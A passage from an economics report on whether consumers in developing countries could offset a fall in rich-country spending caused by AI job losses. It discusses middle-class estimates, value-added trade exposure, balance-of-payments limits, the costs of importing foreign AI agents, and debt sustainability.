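| 70 trillion dollars of spending a year, September 2026 | All households, worldwide | Market rates, judging by the World Bank's totals |
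| 61 to 101 trillion dollars of spending, 2026 to 2036 | People aged 15 and over, worldwide | Probably nominal dollars |
| 2.8 to 3.8 billion middle-class adults, 2026 to 2036 | People aged 15 and over, emerging markets | Line in PPP |

A reader who took the two totals of about 101 trillion dollars for the same thing would be nine years out.

The 113 million newcomers account for less than a fifth of the 2.9 trillion dollar increase. At 13 dollars a day, they spend 536 billion PPP dollars a year in total, and they were already spending most of that before they crossed the line. About 40 million of them are Indians, who together spend about 54 billion dollars a year at the market-rate value of the threshold, 3.65 dollars a day.

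World Data Lab's *The World Consumer Outlook 2025* (2024) projects, in nominal dollars, that people who spend more than 80 dollars a day will account for 58 per cent of the growth in consumer spending in 2025. Half the growth comes from existing consumers getting richer and about a third from new consumers. That third works out at almost 8,000 dollars per new consumer, far more than someone at the threshold for counting as a consumer spends, so the group may also include babies born into better-off families.

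To fill the gap, emerging-market spending would have to exceed forecasts by trillions of dollars. When World Data Lab revised its 2026 forecasts after that year's oil price shock, its largest increase for any country was 11.5 billion PPP dollars, for India. Caballero and Sampaio (2025), in *How the world has achieved middle-class dominance, against the odds*, describe an optimistic scenario in which the United States, the European Union and China ease tariffs and carry out reforms. In that scenario, 35 million more people join the middle class by 2027. At 13 dollars a day each, they would spend about 170 billion PPP dollars a year. This figure leaves out existing consumers, who would presumably spend more too.

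Chinese and Indian households raised their combined spending by 2 trillion dollars at market rates between 2019 and 2023, though the pandemic slowed them. To fill the gap, they would have to add that much again on top of what they would have spent anyway. They could do this without producing more if they saved less, but Oxford Economics expects saving rates in emerging markets to fall only marginally over the next few decades.

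### How high to draw the middle-class line

World Data Lab projects that the number of middle-class adults in emerging markets will rise by 930 million between 2026 and 2036, while the number in developed countries will fall from 710 million to 670 million. *The Consumer profile*, by EBANX, a Brazilian payments company that uses World Data Lab's data, defines the lower middle class as people spending 13 to 45 PPP dollars a day, the core as 45 to 90 and the upper middle class as 90 to 130. It classes people above 130 as rich. The middle class is therefore so broad that some members can spend ten times as much as others.

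Many people in the consumer class are near its lower limit. Asia has almost 60 per cent of the world's consumer class but only about 30 per cent of consumer spending, and its average consumer spends 20 dollars a day, according to *Asia's consumer tipping point* (Caballero and Fengler, 2024). Some of the people near the limit will drop out of the class again. Mastercard reports that more than 100 million Latin Americans, about a quarter of the region's middle class, live just above the 13-dollar line, and that 14 million people fell below it in 2020.

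Oxford Economics counts far fewer people. Its *The future of the middle class in emerging markets* (2024) covers 32 countries with 95 per cent of the emerging markets' population, and puts the middle class at 354 million households in 2024 and 687 million in 2034, nearly half of them in China. The 2026 update forecasts just over 670 million in 2035, slightly below the earlier forecast for 2034.

These counts must use a higher line than World Data Lab's. *APAC's middle class*, written by Colin Bridge for the property company JLL, cites an Oxford Economics line of 20,000 PPP dollars a year per household, or just under 14 dollars a day per person in a family of four. At that line, Asia-Pacific alone will have more than a billion middle-class households by 2034, so the count of 687 million for all emerging markets must use a higher one. Euromonitor's *The rise of a higher income middle class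 in emerging markets* uses a range of 15,000 to 45,000 PPP dollars per household and finds 679 million households as early as 2018.

The difference is largest in India. World Data Lab counts nearly 700 million Indians as middle class. In *The Future of the Middle Class in Emerging Markets*, written for Oxford Economics, Bozadzhieva (2026) expects India's middle class to more than double to 60 million households in five years, which means it has fewer than 30 million now. At four or five people to a household, that is at most 150 million people, less than a quarter of World Data Lab's number. The larger count is suitable for estimating the market for cheap goods such as shampoo sachets, but Oxford Economics' is better for estimating the market for cars.

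### What new consumers buy

People who have just crossed the line spend most of their money locally. The statistician Ernst Engel observed in the nineteenth century that families spend a smaller share of their budget on food as they get richer, although they spend more on it in total. Our World in Data charts the same pattern across countries. The US Department of Agriculture's *Share of consumer expenditures on food at home outpaces other consumption categories* finds that food at home is the largest expense for low- and middle-income households.

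The average member of World Data Lab's consumer class, which includes Americans, spends 14,022 dollars a year, of which 25 per cent goes on housing, 16 per cent on food and drink, and 14 per cent on transport. Someone at the 13-dollar-a-day line has only about 4,700 PPP dollars a year. In India that is worth about 1,300 dollars at the market rate, which leaves little for imports after food, rent, bus fares and school.

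Firms in rich countries mostly export things like aircraft, machine tools, medicines, cars, software and financial services. Households do not buy aircraft or machine tools, though an airline may order more planes when more people can afford to fly. Medicines are a better prospect, but richer countries still dominate that market. High-income countries accounted for 55 per cent of world health spending in 2021, even at purchasing power parity, compared with about a third of world food spending, according to the World Bank.

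Much of the lost demand would also be for things that rich countries don't export. A laid-off accountant in Cleveland eats out less, puts off repairing the roof and takes a child out of daycare. A family in Jakarta can't replace that spending, however much it earns, so Cleveland's cooks and roofers would recover their income only if someone nearby spent more.

Digital products are the optimists' strongest case, because they cost almost nothing to deliver and people on modest incomes already buy them. EBANX reports that Indian households do 22 per cent of their spending online in 2026, against 9.8 per cent in the United States. In a group of emerging markets it studied, it projects that online spending will grow by about 6.8 per cent a year to 2035 on non-essentials and 5.7 per cent on essentials. World Data Lab expects online gaming to grow from 209 billion dollars in 2026 to 776 billion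 in 2036, when emerging markets would make up 58 per cent of the total.

This market is small beside the gap. Even if rich-country firms took all the gaming revenue from emerging markets in 2036, they would receive about 450 billion dollars, and forecasters already expect that spending. Some online shopping is for groceries and clothes from local sellers, so that money would not go to rich-country firms. Many newcomers to the middle class are also too poor to shop online. World Data Lab estimates that the share of adults in emerging markets who buy online passes half only above 32 dollars a day, more than twice the threshold for joining the middle class.

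Firms in rich countries may find it easier to look for richer customers at home. World Data Lab and the market research firm NielsenIQ project that spending by affluent people in advanced economies will grow by 30 per cent by 2036, while spending by everyone else there falls by 7 per cent. In Europe, World Data Lab expects affluent consumers to drive almost 80 per cent of spending growth over the next ten years. That growth depends on affluent households keeping their incomes, and many of them work in the kinds of office jobs that AI may take.

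## How much of developing countries' income depends on rich-country buyers?

A seamstress in Dhaka has wages to spend partly because people in Hamburg and Chicago buy the shirts she sews. The more developing countries' income depends on spending in rich countries, the less their consumers could make up for a fall in that spending. Rich-country spending affects incomes in developing countries through exports of goods, services such as tourism, money migrants send home, and commodity prices.

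### Shirts, holidays, remittances and copper

The *World Development Report 2026* (World Bank, 2026) compares the shares of each developing region's goods exports that went to the United States, the European Union, China and India in 2024. It concludes that developing countries depend heavily on a few large buyers. In some regions, one of these four buyers took more than 40 per cent of exports. The regional figures exclude exports from China and India themselves.

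Some countries rely mostly on one customer. In 2024, exports to the United States were worth about 30 per cent of GDP for Vietnam and 27.6 per cent for Mexico, according to The Jakarta Post's *Vietnam's US exports account for 30 percent of GDP* (2025). Bangladesh's exports are more spread out but still go largely to rich countries. Clothing makes up over 80 per cent of its exports, and the United States, Germany, Britain and Spain buy 46 per cent of all its exports, according to Bank of Scotland's *Foreign trade figures of Bangladesh*.

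Services add to these totals. A German's holiday in Thailand counts as a Thai export because foreign money pays for it. Holidays are among the easier things for households to give up when they are worried about their jobs. Developing countries also sell call-centre and software work, which AI threatens directly, and also indirectly if it lowers customers' incomes.

The UN migration agency IOM's *World Migration Report 2026* (2026) estimates that migrants sent 685 billion dollars to low- and middle-income countries in 2024. That is only about 2.5 per cent of what households in emerging and developing economies spend, but some countries depend on remittances. World Finance's *Money without borders* counts at least 77 countries where remittances exceed 3 per cent of GDP and about 30 where they exceed 10 per cent. The Swedish aid agency Sida's *Development Economics Brief* (2026) finds that remittances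 have grown relative to GDP over the last 15 years in every developing region except for East Asia and the Pacific and for Europe and Central Asia.

According to the UN's economic department, UN DESA (2025), remittances have held steady recently partly because job markets are strong in the countries where migrants work. AI displacement could weaken those markets. A Honduran roofer in Texas is less exposed than an Indian software engineer in California, though the roofer could also lose work if laid-off office workers put off repairs. Many South Asian migrants work in the Gulf states, which the IMF classes as emerging economies, and their jobs depend more on the price of oil than on American salaries.

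A commodity exporter can lose income when rich countries buy less, even if it sells nothing to them. Copper has a world price, so if Americans buy fewer cars and houses, Zambia earns less for the copper it ships to China. If copper exports are 20 per cent of a country's GDP and the price falls by 10 per cent, the country loses income worth 2 per cent of GDP, even if its mines ship as much as before. The World Bank has found that nearly all of the 26 poorest economies export commodities and face frequent booms and busts, Arab News reported.

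Countries that import commodities gain from the same price falls. Prices also move for many reasons besides household spending in rich countries. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumes that oil will average 95.74 dollars a barrel in 2026 and 87.39 in 2027. A country that earns 30 per cent of its GDP from oil would lose about 2.6 per cent of GDP from that fall alone. Data centres need copper, so the AI buildout pushes its price up.

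### Finding the final customer

Customs statistics are a poor guide to who ultimately pays for a country's exports, because they record only where each shipment goes next. tralac's *WTO releases new statistical profiles on global value chains* explains that a country early in a production chain may trade very little with the people who buy the finished product.

Suppose a Vietnamese factory buys $12 of Korean chips, builds them into a camera module and sells it to a Chinese factory for $30. The Chinese factory puts the module into a tablet, which it sells to an American shopper for $50.

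| Shipment | Customs value, dollars | Value the seller added, dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, Korea to Vietnam | 12 | 12 |
| Camera module, Vietnam to China | 30 | 18 |
| Tablet, China to the United States | 50 | 20 |
| Total | 92 | 50 |

The customs records show 92 dollars of trade for a 50-dollar tablet, with Vietnam selling to China but not to the United States. But if the American buyer doesn't buy the tablet, Vietnam loses the 18 dollars that would have paid its workers and factory owners.

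Those 18 dollars are Vietnamese domestic value added in American final demand. Value added is what a firm receives for its products minus what it pays other firms for inputs, so it covers wages, profits and some taxes. Final demand is consumption, investment and government spending, so it excludes purchases of parts that go into something else. A country's domestic value added in foreign final demand is therefore all the income it earns from what foreigners buy for final use, even when another country sells it to them.

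Economists calculate this for whole economies from tables of what each industry in each country buys from every other. If f is a list of final purchases and the matrix A gives the inputs needed per dollar of each product, the total output needed is

x = f + Af + A²f + … = (I − A)⁻¹f

where I is the identity matrix. In the example, f is the 50-dollar tablet, Af is the 30-dollar module and A²f is the 12-dollar chips. The Chinese factory adds 0.4 of the price of its product, the Vietnamese factory 0.6 and the Korean one all of it, which gives 20, 18 and 12 dollars. OECD's *Trade in Value Added* (2025) does this for 81 economies, up to 2022.

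Trade linked to such chains equals about 17 per cent of world GDP, roughly half of all trade, according to the OECD's *Global value chains remain at record highs in 2024 despite global shocks* (2026). The chains also spread a fall in demand to countries that supply parts but don't sell the finished product. The Japanese bank Nomura's *In an interconnected world, the impact from higher US tariffs* estimates that American tariffs on Mexico and Canada would hurt Malaysia, Thailand, South Korea and Singapore most within Asia, mainly because they supply electronics for products that Mexico and Canada sell to the United States.

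### Four countries' exposure

Vietnam earns more than half of its foreign income from rich countries. AMRO, a research body that monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea (known as ASEAN+3), uses the OECD data in *A More Regionally Anchored ASEAN+3* (2026) to trace which foreign countries consume Vietnamese value added. In 2022 the United States consumed 30.7 per cent of the total, the European Union 10.8, China 17.0 and the rest of ASEAN+3 18.7. Japan and South Korea made up about 11 points of that last figure, so together with the United States and the EU they accounted for about 53 per cent, before counting smaller rich buyers such as Britain, Australia and Singapore.

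Rich-country demand generates an estimated 15 to 24 per cent of Vietnam's GDP, depending on the method. Nomura calculates that American demand generates 8.9 per cent of GDP, directly and through third countries, although its figures put Vietnam's exports to the United States at a quarter of GDP. If the United States accounts for 30.7 per cent of foreign demand and rich countries together account for 53 per cent, rich countries generate about 15 per cent of GDP. A rougher method starts from total exports, which the economist Pham The Anh, quoted in antidumping.vn's *Viet Nam's export-led growth leaves little value at home*, puts at more than 80 per cent of GDP. If 56 per cent of the value of those exports is Vietnamese, as it is for clothing, and rich countries buy 53 per cent of that, the result is about 24 per cent.

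The clothing figures come from OECD data collected in Sheng Lu Fashion's *Patterns of Global Textile and Apparel Trade* (2025). Clothing is a small part of India's and Mexico's exports, so these figures are only a rough guide to their other exports.

| | Exports, per cent of GDP | Foreign share of export value, per cent | Income from rich-country buyers, per cent of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | More than 80 | 44 (clothing) | 15 to 24 |
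| Mexico | 27.6 (goods to the United States only) | 33 (assumed) | 18 (United States only) |
| Bangladesh | Less than 15.5 | About 33 (textiles sold to the United States) | Less than 10 |
| India | 22 | 21 (clothing) | About 9, if rich countries buy half its exports |

In Mexico, foreign suppliers provide 27.3 per cent of the value of clothing exports. The table uses a somewhat higher assumed share for exports as a whole, because *A review of Mexico's participation in global value chains* describes a large foreign contribution to industries that mainly assemble imported parts.

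Bangladesh's trade is small relative to its economy, though the country is known for exporting garments. Exports and imports together come to 31 per cent of GDP, and it imports more than it exports. According to UN economists writing in Business Recorder, suppliers in other countries, including the United States, accounted for about a third of the value of the textiles Bangladesh sold to the United States in 2022. The table excludes the money that Bangladesh's many workers abroad send home.

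Some of the income in the last column does not reach local households. Foreign investment drove the growth of Vietnam's factories, as Jones describes in an OECD publication, so part of the profit belongs to foreign owners. But workers are more exposed to a fall in rich-country demand than the owners' share suggests. According to VGP News, a Vietnamese government outlet, the International Labour Organization found that the industries most involved in supply chains employ more women and young people than other industries and offer more formal jobs.

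### What a fall in rich-country spending would cost

A country's loss depends on three things:

fall in income ≈ s × d × m

Here s is the share of national income a country earns from rich-country final demand, d is the proportional fall in that demand, and m is a domestic multiplier, which accounts for losses spreading through the local economy. If a factory worker loses 100 dollars and spends 33 dollars less on local products, local shopkeepers and farmers lose 33 dollars and cut their own local spending by 11, and so on. The total loss is about 150 dollars, so m is about 1.5. A country that imports much of what it consumes has a smaller multiplier, because more of the cut in spending falls on foreign producers.

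The central estimate of the demand gap is 2.1 trillion dollars a year, which is about 5 per cent of household spending in rich countries and about 3 per cent of their total final demand, which also includes government purchases and investment. For countries that mainly sell consumer goods, the gap is closer to 5 per cent.

For Vietnam, with s between 15 and 24 per cent, the loss is

0.15 × 0.05 × 1.5 = 1.1 per cent of income, up to 0.24 × 0.05 × 1.5 = 1.8 per cent

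The OECD expects Vietnam's GDP to grow by 6.2 per cent in 2026 (VietnamPlus, *Vietnam's economy set to maintain solid recovery through 2026–2027*, 2025). If household consumption grows at the same rate, Vietnam would lose two to three and a half months of normal growth. India would lose 0.09 × 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.7 per cent, or about one month's growth at its recent rate of 7.7 per cent. Mexico would lose about 1.4 per cent, which is more serious because its economy has usually grown by only about 2 per cent a year.

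These losses would double if AI removed 20 per cent of rich-country labour income instead of 10. If the gap opened over ten years, the losses would be hard to notice in any one year.

Using gross exports instead of value added can make the loss look much bigger. Kaohoon International's *Vietnam Faces Sharpest Loss among Southeast Asia Nations from US Exports* describes a UN Development Programme scenario in which tariffs reduce Vietnam's exports to the United States by 19.2 per cent, which it equates to about 5 per cent of GDP. That is roughly the value of 19.2 per cent of Vietnam's gross exports to the United States. With Nomura's value-added figure and a multiplier of 1.5, the loss is 2.6 per cent of GDP.

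The formula can also understate the damage, because people cut back more on traded goods such as phones and furniture than on rent. In 2008–09, trade fell much further than income. *Foreign Demand Shocks and Domestic Value Added*, a World Bank working paper by Agarwal, Barattieri and Mattoo, found that Vietnamese firms that received more American orders also exported more to other countries and increased the Vietnamese share of their products' value. If this also works in reverse, firms that lose American orders may export less to other countries too.

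For developing economies as a whole, the feedback is significant but smaller than the original gap. Suppose they earn 10 per cent of their income from rich-country buyers, about as much as Bangladesh and India do. A 5 per cent fall in rich-country spending would then cost them 0.75 per cent of their income. If consumption fell in proportion, their households would spend about 200 billion dollars less out of 27 trillion, which would widen the gap in world spending from 2.1 trillion dollars to 2.3 trillion.

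### Selling to each other

Developing countries depend less on rich-country buyers than they used to. AMRO calculates that in 2000 the United States accounted for 31.4 per cent of the value added that ASEAN+3 countries other than China earned from foreign final demand. By 2022 its share had fallen to 19.2 per cent, while the share from within the region had risen from 28.1 to 39.2 per cent. This change barely shows in customs data, where the share of the region's gross goods exports sold within the region stayed at around 40 per cent. China accounts for about half of the regional demand, and the region now makes up more of world final demand than the United States does.

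But AMRO's region includes Japan, South Korea, Hong Kong and Singapore, all advanced economies. Japan, South Korea and Hong Kong provide about 8.5 of the region's 39.2 percentage points. Adding them to the United States and the EU brings the rich-country share to about 39 per cent, compared with about 31 for China and Southeast Asia. The exporters in these figures also include Japan and South Korea, so the group is richer than developing economies alone.

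Sales to a country can also rise while its share of the total falls. BOFIT (2025), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, found no significant decoupling between the United States and China in the OECD data. Each country's share of the other's foreign earnings has fallen because other countries' purchases have grown faster.

Trade in parts still makes Asia look more self-sufficient than it is. Krishna Srinivasan of the IMF said in October 2025 that Asia sells about 60 per cent of its exports within the region, mostly parts and materials, but only 30 per cent of its final goods (Profit, *IMF urges Asia to cut trade barriers to beat US tariffs*).

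Large economies are best protected because most of their customers are at home. India earns more than four fifths of its income from Indian buyers, according to the estimates above, and BBVA Research also expects India's domestic market to cushion it from foreign shocks (*An input-output table analysis on US's "reciprocal" tariffs impact on Asian countries*, 2025). China sells a great deal to the United States, but Nomura estimates that the value added in China from those sales is only 1.8 per cent of the country's GDP.

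Exporters also adapted when the United States raised tariffs in 2025. China's exports to the United States fell by 20 per cent, but it sold more to Asia, Europe and Canada, according to the Asian Development Bank's *Trade and Global Value Chains* (2026). Vietnam's total exports grew by 17 per cent. The World Bank found that manufacturing export orders were growing at the end of the year in nearly 30 per cent of countries with varied export markets, compared with 18 per cent of those that relied on fewer markets.

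Finding new customers would be harder if households in America, Europe and Japan all cut their spending at the same time. In 2025 exporters faced new barriers in one rich market while demand elsewhere held up. Some of that demand came from companies building data centres, which helped sustain orders at Asian factories. The WTO's *Global Trade Outlook 2026* (2026) attributes almost half of that year's growth in goods trade to AI-related investment.

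## How would developing countries pay for what they import?

For households in developing economies to buy what displaced workers in rich countries no longer buy, their countries would have to import more and find the foreign currency to pay for it. On the figures used earlier, emerging and developing economies produce roughly $49 trillion a year. To fill the whole $2.1 trillion gap, they would have to spend another 4.3 per cent of that abroad every year. Countries that export far more than they import, above all China, could pay for this by saving less. Most others would have to earn more abroad or borrow.

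### Exports as a speed limit

Thirlwall (1979), in *The balance of payments constraint as an explanation of international growth rate differences*, put a number on the external constraint, the limit that paying for imports sets on growth. The formula, now known as Thirlwall's law, uses the income elasticity of demand for imports, π, which is the percentage by which imports rise when national income rises by 1 per cent. If income grows at a rate y, imports grow at πy. When the prices of home and foreign goods keep the same ratio to each other, trade stays in balance only if exports grow at that rate too. The fastest growth a country can sustain without a widening deficit is therefore

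y = x/π

where x is the growth rate of exports.

British exports grew by 4.46 per cent a year between 1953 and 1976, and imports rose by 1.51 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income (π = 1.51). Britain could therefore grow by 4.46/1.51 = 2.95 per cent a year before imports outgrew exports. It actually grew by 2.71 per cent. Japan's limit was 13.15 per cent, but it grew by only 8.55 per cent because its factories could not expand any faster, and it built up a large surplus.

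The limit would tighten if AI displacement cut spending in rich countries. A developing country whose exports grow by 6 per cent a year and whose π is 1.5 can grow by 4 per cent. If its customers in rich countries cut back and export growth slows to 4.5 per cent, the limit falls to 3 per cent. If its own households also start spending more of any extra income on foreign software, as rich-country exporters hope, and π rises to 2, the limit falls to 2.25 per cent.

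A cheaper currency would help for a while by making exports more competitive. Thirlwall pointed out that one devaluation can't raise the growth rate permanently, so the currency would have to keep falling. If a country ignores the balance-of-payments limit on growth, its foreign debt grows faster than its income. In *Criticisms and defences of the balance-of-payments constrained growth model*, McCombie (2011) writes that lenders then usually lose confidence, and a debt and currency crisis follows.

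The main criticism, which McCombie first made in 1981, is that the law may be little more than arithmetic. If an economist estimates π by dividing import growth by income growth, x/π equals actual growth whenever exports and imports grow at the same rate, whatever the cause. The law would then fit even a country whose growth depended entirely on its schools and factories. McCombie later answered that the estimates of π come from statistical studies that also allow for prices. If prices kept trade in balance, those studies should find that prices have large effects on imports, but they mostly find small ones.

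Paul Krugman accepted the pattern but argued that growth causes exports, because fast-growing countries develop new products and sell them abroad. If so, developing countries could pay for more imports by growing. McCombie finds this implausible for a country that mainly exports coffee. Blecker (2022), in *Post-Keynesian Approaches to International and Development Economics*, presents another objection, from the economist Arslan Razmi. Razmi argues that a small country can sell as much as it can produce at the world price, so its exports depend on how much it invests in factories and not on foreign demand. This argument fits Honduras better than India, and even a small exporter earns less if the world price falls.

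These objections are about whether a country can raise its export earnings by its own efforts. Even if they are right, the country still has to pay for its imports. Blecker also notes that two large economies can both grow faster without unbalancing trade if they expand together, while one that expands alone runs into deficits. If AI cut incomes in rich countries, developing countries would be expanding alone.

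### The bill for foreign AI

AI may add to the import bill directly. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models a country whose firms use foreign AI agents, software that carries out whole tasks, to do work that local people used to do. An accounting firm in São Paulo can serve more clients this way, but part of what its Brazilian clients pay now goes abroad.

The economy in the model has three parts: tradable goods and services, local services that can use agents, and work that only people can do, such as care. Households spend a share γT of their money on the first and γN on the second. Foreign AI suppliers receive a share μT of the revenue of tradable producers and μN of the revenue of local services. The country neither borrows nor lends, so its tradable output, YT, has to cover the tradables that its own people use and the payments to AI suppliers in both sectors:

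YT = γT E + μT YT + μN γN E

where E is total spending. Solving for E gives

E = (1 − μT)YT / (γT + γN μN)

Suppose that households spend 30 per cent of their money on tradables and 50 per cent on local services, and that tradable output is 30. At first nobody uses foreign AI. Then local services start paying 10 per cent of their revenue to foreign suppliers.

| | Without foreign AI | With foreign AI in local services |
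|---|---|---|
| Tradable output | 30 | 30 |
| Total spending | 100 | 85.7 |
| Spending on tradables | 30 | 25.7 |
| Spending on local services | 50 | 42.9 |
| Part of that paid to foreign AI suppliers | 0 | 4.3 |
| Spending on work only people can do | 20 | 17.1 |

If a country that originally spends 100 pays foreign suppliers 4.3 for AI agents, its spending falls by 14.3. It can pay the suppliers only with tradables that its own people give up, and since tradables are 30 per cent of what people buy, total spending has to fall by 4.3/0.3. To restore its original spending, the country would have to raise tradable output from 30 to 35, or by about 17 per cent. If exporters also paid 5 per cent of their revenue for foreign agents, output would have to rise by 23 per cent. Alternatively, the country could borrow 5 a year for as long as it used the agents.

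As long as trade balances, selling AI to developing countries does not raise rich countries' combined net exports to them. In the example, the country's people use 4.3 fewer tradables, which it exports or no longer imports, so its net purchases from the rest of the world are still zero. If half of the 27 trillion dollars that households in developing economies spend went on local services, and a tenth of that went to foreign AI suppliers, the suppliers would earn about 1.35 trillion dollars a year. That is nearly two thirds of the central estimate of the gap, but with balanced trade these sales would replace sales by companies that make goods.

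### When agents are worth the price

Levy Yeyati then asks how cheap agents have to be before the country gains from them. The supplier and the buyer split the saving. Suppose a local worker does a task for $100 and an agent costs the supplier $20 to run. If the supplier has enough bargaining power to keep a quarter of the $80 saving, it charges $40.

In Brazil, further use of agents lowers value added at constant prices once the supplier's share exceeds about 0.15 in local services or 0.66 in tradables, however little the agents cost to run. Starting from no AI, agents therefore raise value added only if they do $100 worth of work for less than about $15 in local services or $66 among exporters. An agent that does this work for $40 raises Brazil's value added if an exporter hires it but lowers it if a local accounting firm does, though both firms save the same amount.

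The difference arises because the exporter can use its lower costs to cut its price, sell more to foreigners and earn the dollars that pay for the agents, while the accounting firm's customers are all at home. In the model, a firm that spent $100 on a task keeps spending $100 on it. If agents do the same work for $40, the firm gets two and a half times as much done, but the whole $100 now leaves the country. Its clients get more accounting, and the country has less income to spend on everything else.

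Mexico's thresholds are 0.17 and 0.45. The lower figure for Mexican tradables reflects a high share of profits in the national accounts, which in the model implies that exporters can't easily expand. Levy Yeyati warns against treating the figure as a measure of how adaptable Mexican exporters are. Gains are much more likely if the export sector is more responsive.

Income and consumption can move in opposite directions. If income falls by 14 per cent but local services, which make up half of household spending, become 27 per cent cheaper while other prices stay the same, people can buy as much as before. A larger price cut would let them consume more than before. Levy Yeyati therefore calculates separate export targets for maintaining income and maintaining consumption, and the second is easier to meet. A supplier with strong bargaining power prevents this gain by keeping its price close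 to the cost of a local worker, even when its own costs fall sharply.

All these losses arise only once wages have fallen to the lowest level people will accept, so that those who lose their jobs stop working. While wages can still fall, displaced workers move into other jobs, and cheaper agents raise the country's output. A developing country where wages are well above that floor could therefore gain overall from the same agents, though its workers would earn less.

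Two further effects could make imports harder to pay for. If AI also makes a country's exports cheaper on world markets, the country has to sell more of them to pay for the same AI agents. Levy Yeyati tests hypothetical price falls of 25 and 50 per cent, and both reduce the range of cases in which consumption rises. Local skills may also decline. Once accounting firms stop training juniors, going back to human staff becomes expensive, so the AI supplier can charge more when the contract is renewed, although competition from a rival would limit the increase.

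The figures for Brazil and Mexico estimate how an economy with a given structure would respond to AI, rather than measuring its effects there now. The shares of spending and profit come from national accounts for 2014, before generative AI. Levy Yeyati tries a range of values for how many tasks agents take over, what they cost to run and how suppliers and buyers split the savings, because published data can't yet establish them. The list price of a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the system behind the first ChatGPT, fell from 20 dollars to 7 cents per million tokens (small pieces of text) in the two years to October 2024, but list prices don't measure what an agent costs to complete a task such as preparing a set of accounts. The finding that local services would suffer losses is more reliable than the exact thresholds, which also depend on the assumption that trade has to balance.

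### Fees that leave the country

In the main model of *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025), a country buys AI from a single foreign company, which can charge firms for each use and a fixed fee for access. Neither charge becomes wages or profits in the importing country. The usage charge raises prices, and the access fee reduces the number of firms because fewer can cover their fixed costs. If a firm has fixed costs of $100,000 and the supplier adds an access fee of $25,000, a fifth of the firms disappear, even before the country's income falls.

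The supplier usually raises its fees until firms are only just willing to use AI. Higher fees do not bring back the jobs, because firms that have reorganised around AI no longer need the workers it replaced. Those workers can lose through both lower wages and higher prices. If a government caps one of the supplier's two fees, the supplier will raise the other, so Athey and Scott Morton recommend regulating both. When AI is cheap, the country as a whole usually gains, though displaced workers may not.

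The results of both models depend on who owns the AI. If a Brazilian company supplied the agents, its profits would stay in Brazil, and its owners would spend or invest part of them there. Athey and Scott Morton also suggest that open AI models, which anyone can download and run, could hold prices down. A firm that runs one on its own computers doesn't pay a supplier for each task, but it still has to buy the chips, mostly from abroad.

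### Who would lend the money

If developing countries' exports can't pay for the extra imports, foreigners would have to lend them the difference. If rich-country households spend 2.1 trillion dollars less while output there holds up, people in those countries, mainly the owners of AI, are saving more. They could lend that money to developing countries, which would use it to buy rich countries' exports.

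Textbook economics predicts that savings will flow from rich countries to poor ones, because an extra machine should be worth more in a country that has few of them. In 1990, Robert Lucas asked why so little capital did so. American output per worker was about 15 times India's, and in the standard model that implied a return on new capital 58 times as high in India. Lucas thought that differences in skill explained much of the puzzle. Counting each American worker as equal to five Indian ones cut the ratio to about 5, and the benefits that skilled workers bring to one another could account for the rest. Lenders may also doubt that a foreign government will let them collect. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas and Olivier Jeanne (2013) found that between 1980 and 2000, the developing countries whose productivity grew fastest tended to attract less foreign capital than others, although theory predicts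 they would attract the most. Their residents saved heavily, and their central banks built up reserves.

The United States, the richest large economy, now borrows heavily from abroad. In Econbrowser's *EconoFact* (2026), Menzie Chinn writes that this money pays for a government deficit of 5.8 per cent of GDP and for private investment, much of it in data centres. The IMF put global imbalances at about 3.8 per cent of world income in 2025. If that figure adds surpluses and deficits together, as the IMF's usually do, the world's current-account deficits came to about 2.3 trillion dollars. Developing countries would have to take on new deficits nearly that large.

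American policy could also send demand to developing countries instead of drawing it from them. Chinn cites estimates that each dollar cut from a rich country's budget deficit reduces its current-account deficit by 35 to 40 cents. If this works in reverse and the US government borrows to support displaced workers, more than a third of the money would add to demand abroad.

Recent lending to developing countries is small compared with the gap of 2.1 trillion dollars. According to the World Bank's *Developing Countries’ External Debt Surges to Record $9.4 Trillion* (2026), their foreign debt grew by 5.5 per cent in 2025, the fastest rise since 2021. That is about 490 billion dollars, less than a quarter of the gap, and part of the increase came from a weaker dollar, which raises the dollar value of debts in other currencies. These countries paid 1.4 trillion dollars in interest and principal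 that year. Long-term lending brought them only 45 billion dollars more than they paid out, after a net outflow of 118 billion in 2024.

Interest makes borrowing for consumption much harder to sustain. If a country borrows an extra 4.3 per cent of its output each year to buy foreign goods, and pays interest by borrowing more, the extra debt as a share of output changes like this:

next year's debt = this year's debt × (1 + r)/(1 + g) + 4.3

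Middle-income countries that borrow from the World Bank on ordinary terms paid an average of 5.5 per cent on new bonds in 2025. If their output in dollars grows by 7 per cent a year, the extra debt from borrowing to pay for imports reaches about 40 per cent of output after ten years. Developing countries together now owe roughly 19 per cent of output. The poorest countries, which qualify for the World Bank's cheapest loans, paid private lenders an average of 8.2 per cent on new loans, the highest rate since 1989. At 8.2 per cent, the interest rate is higher than the growth rate, so the debt ratio rises faster every year.

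Heavy borrowing by developing countries would probably push up the interest rates they pay. The World Bank (2026) also links emerging economies' borrowing costs to the debts of advanced economies. If rich governments borrowed heavily to pay benefits to displaced workers, poorer countries could pay more for their loans.

### How borrowing booms ended

Mexico's households and firms borrowed and spent freely in the early 1990s, after the government opened up banking and trade. The current-account deficit reached about 7 per cent of GDP in 1994. That December the peso collapsed, and in 1995 the economy shrank by about 6 per cent. In Latvia, foreign-owned banks financed a boom in housing and consumption that took the deficit above 20 per cent of GDP in 2006 and 2007. This financing stopped during the global financial crisis, and GDP fell by about 14 per cent in 2009 alone.

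Portugal's boom lasted longer. *Application of the balance-of-payments constrained growth model to Portugal, 1965-2008* finds that the country grew slightly faster than its exports allowed and built up external deficits. In 2011 it needed a rescue from the European Union and the IMF.

In each case spending fell sharply when the lending stopped. If rich-country exporters relied on such customers to fill a demand gap that lasted for decades, the gap would reopen at that point. Lending could also stop just as demand fell in rich countries. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2026) finds that foreign investors other than banks, such as investment funds, react more strongly to global risk than local investors do. If mass layoffs caused share prices in New York to fall, these foreign investors might pull their money out of Brazil or Kenya in the same month.

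### Deficits that can last

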